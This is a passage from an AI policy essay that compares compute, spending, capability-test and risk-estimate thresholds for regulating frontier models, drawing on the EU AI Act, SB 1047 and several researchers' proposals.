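Koessler and colleagues would use compute, capability and risk together. Training compute would be used to select models for a closer look, capability tests to decide when a model needs more safeguards, and risk estimates to help set the thresholds for those tests. A company's spending could be used alongside compute to select models.

Recital 111 of the EU AI Act already calls for supplementing the compute threshold with tests of capability, and says that thresholds could take account of the number of users a model may affect. In his Joint Research Centre study, Vanschoren recommended tests for specific harms, which would be a second trigger alongside general capability.

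Under the state laws, a developer avoids the heaviest duties if it stays below either the compute or the revenue threshold. Casper and colleagues would let cost and compute each trigger duties independently, so a developer would have to stay below both thresholds. Developers can substitute one for the other, for instance by buying expensive data written by people instead of using a lot of computing to generate cheap data. Independent triggers would cover the well-funded start-up with no sales if it had trained a very large model, and a rich company whose best model took little compute. They would still miss the company with 15 employees, so the law would also need something like the Commission's power to designate individual models.

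Suppose a law covers any developer that spends $1 billion a year or trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. The developer must report its plans and incidents and run an agreed set of tests. If a model scores above a set threshold on the hacking tests, the developer must check the identity of users who want its hacking functions. If the estimated risk is still above a set limit with those checks in place, the developer must tell the regulator, which can order more tests before release.

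Critics can fairly object that each additional trigger costs money and gives companies something else to dispute. A company could argue about which research counts as spending, how the testers set up the hacking exercises, and the number of criminal groups. Government experts, who are already scarce, would have to respond to each argument. States may also define the same terms differently. The Center for Data Innovation worries that legal definitions of frontier models will diverge, and wants Congress to have CAISI develop a single definition based on capabilities. That would settle which definition applies, but a regulator would still need something simpler than a capability test to decide which models to test.

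The amount of work depends mostly on the order of the steps. Checking a company's accounts or operation count takes little effort and excludes nearly every developer, so only a few go on to the tests, and fewer still need a risk estimate.

A law with several thresholds has more numbers to keep up to date, and the EU has not yet revised any of its own. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside inspections of AI companies, treats the choice of threshold as less important than the ability to change it later. Thresholds set in dollars partly adjust themselves because, as Hyperdimensional points out, a fixed sum buys more computing every year. SB 1047 eventually required a model to cost more than $100 million as well as exceed 10^26 operations. At Heim and Koessler's prices, $100 million bought about 1.4 × 10^26 operations in 2024. If computing per dollar doubles every 2.1 years, that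 figure grows by about 39 per cent a year, while the largest training runs have grown fivefold a year. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a spending threshold for companies to need changing much less often, because the group of leading companies changes more slowly than their models. But spending is also rising, so a $1 billion threshold will probably cover more companies each year.

Disputes over the risk estimate would be most bitter if the estimate were binding. In the hypothetical example, a company could avoid a ban by persuading the regulator that its model would attract 12 criminal groups rather than 13. If the estimate only led to further tests, the company would have much less to gain from that argument.
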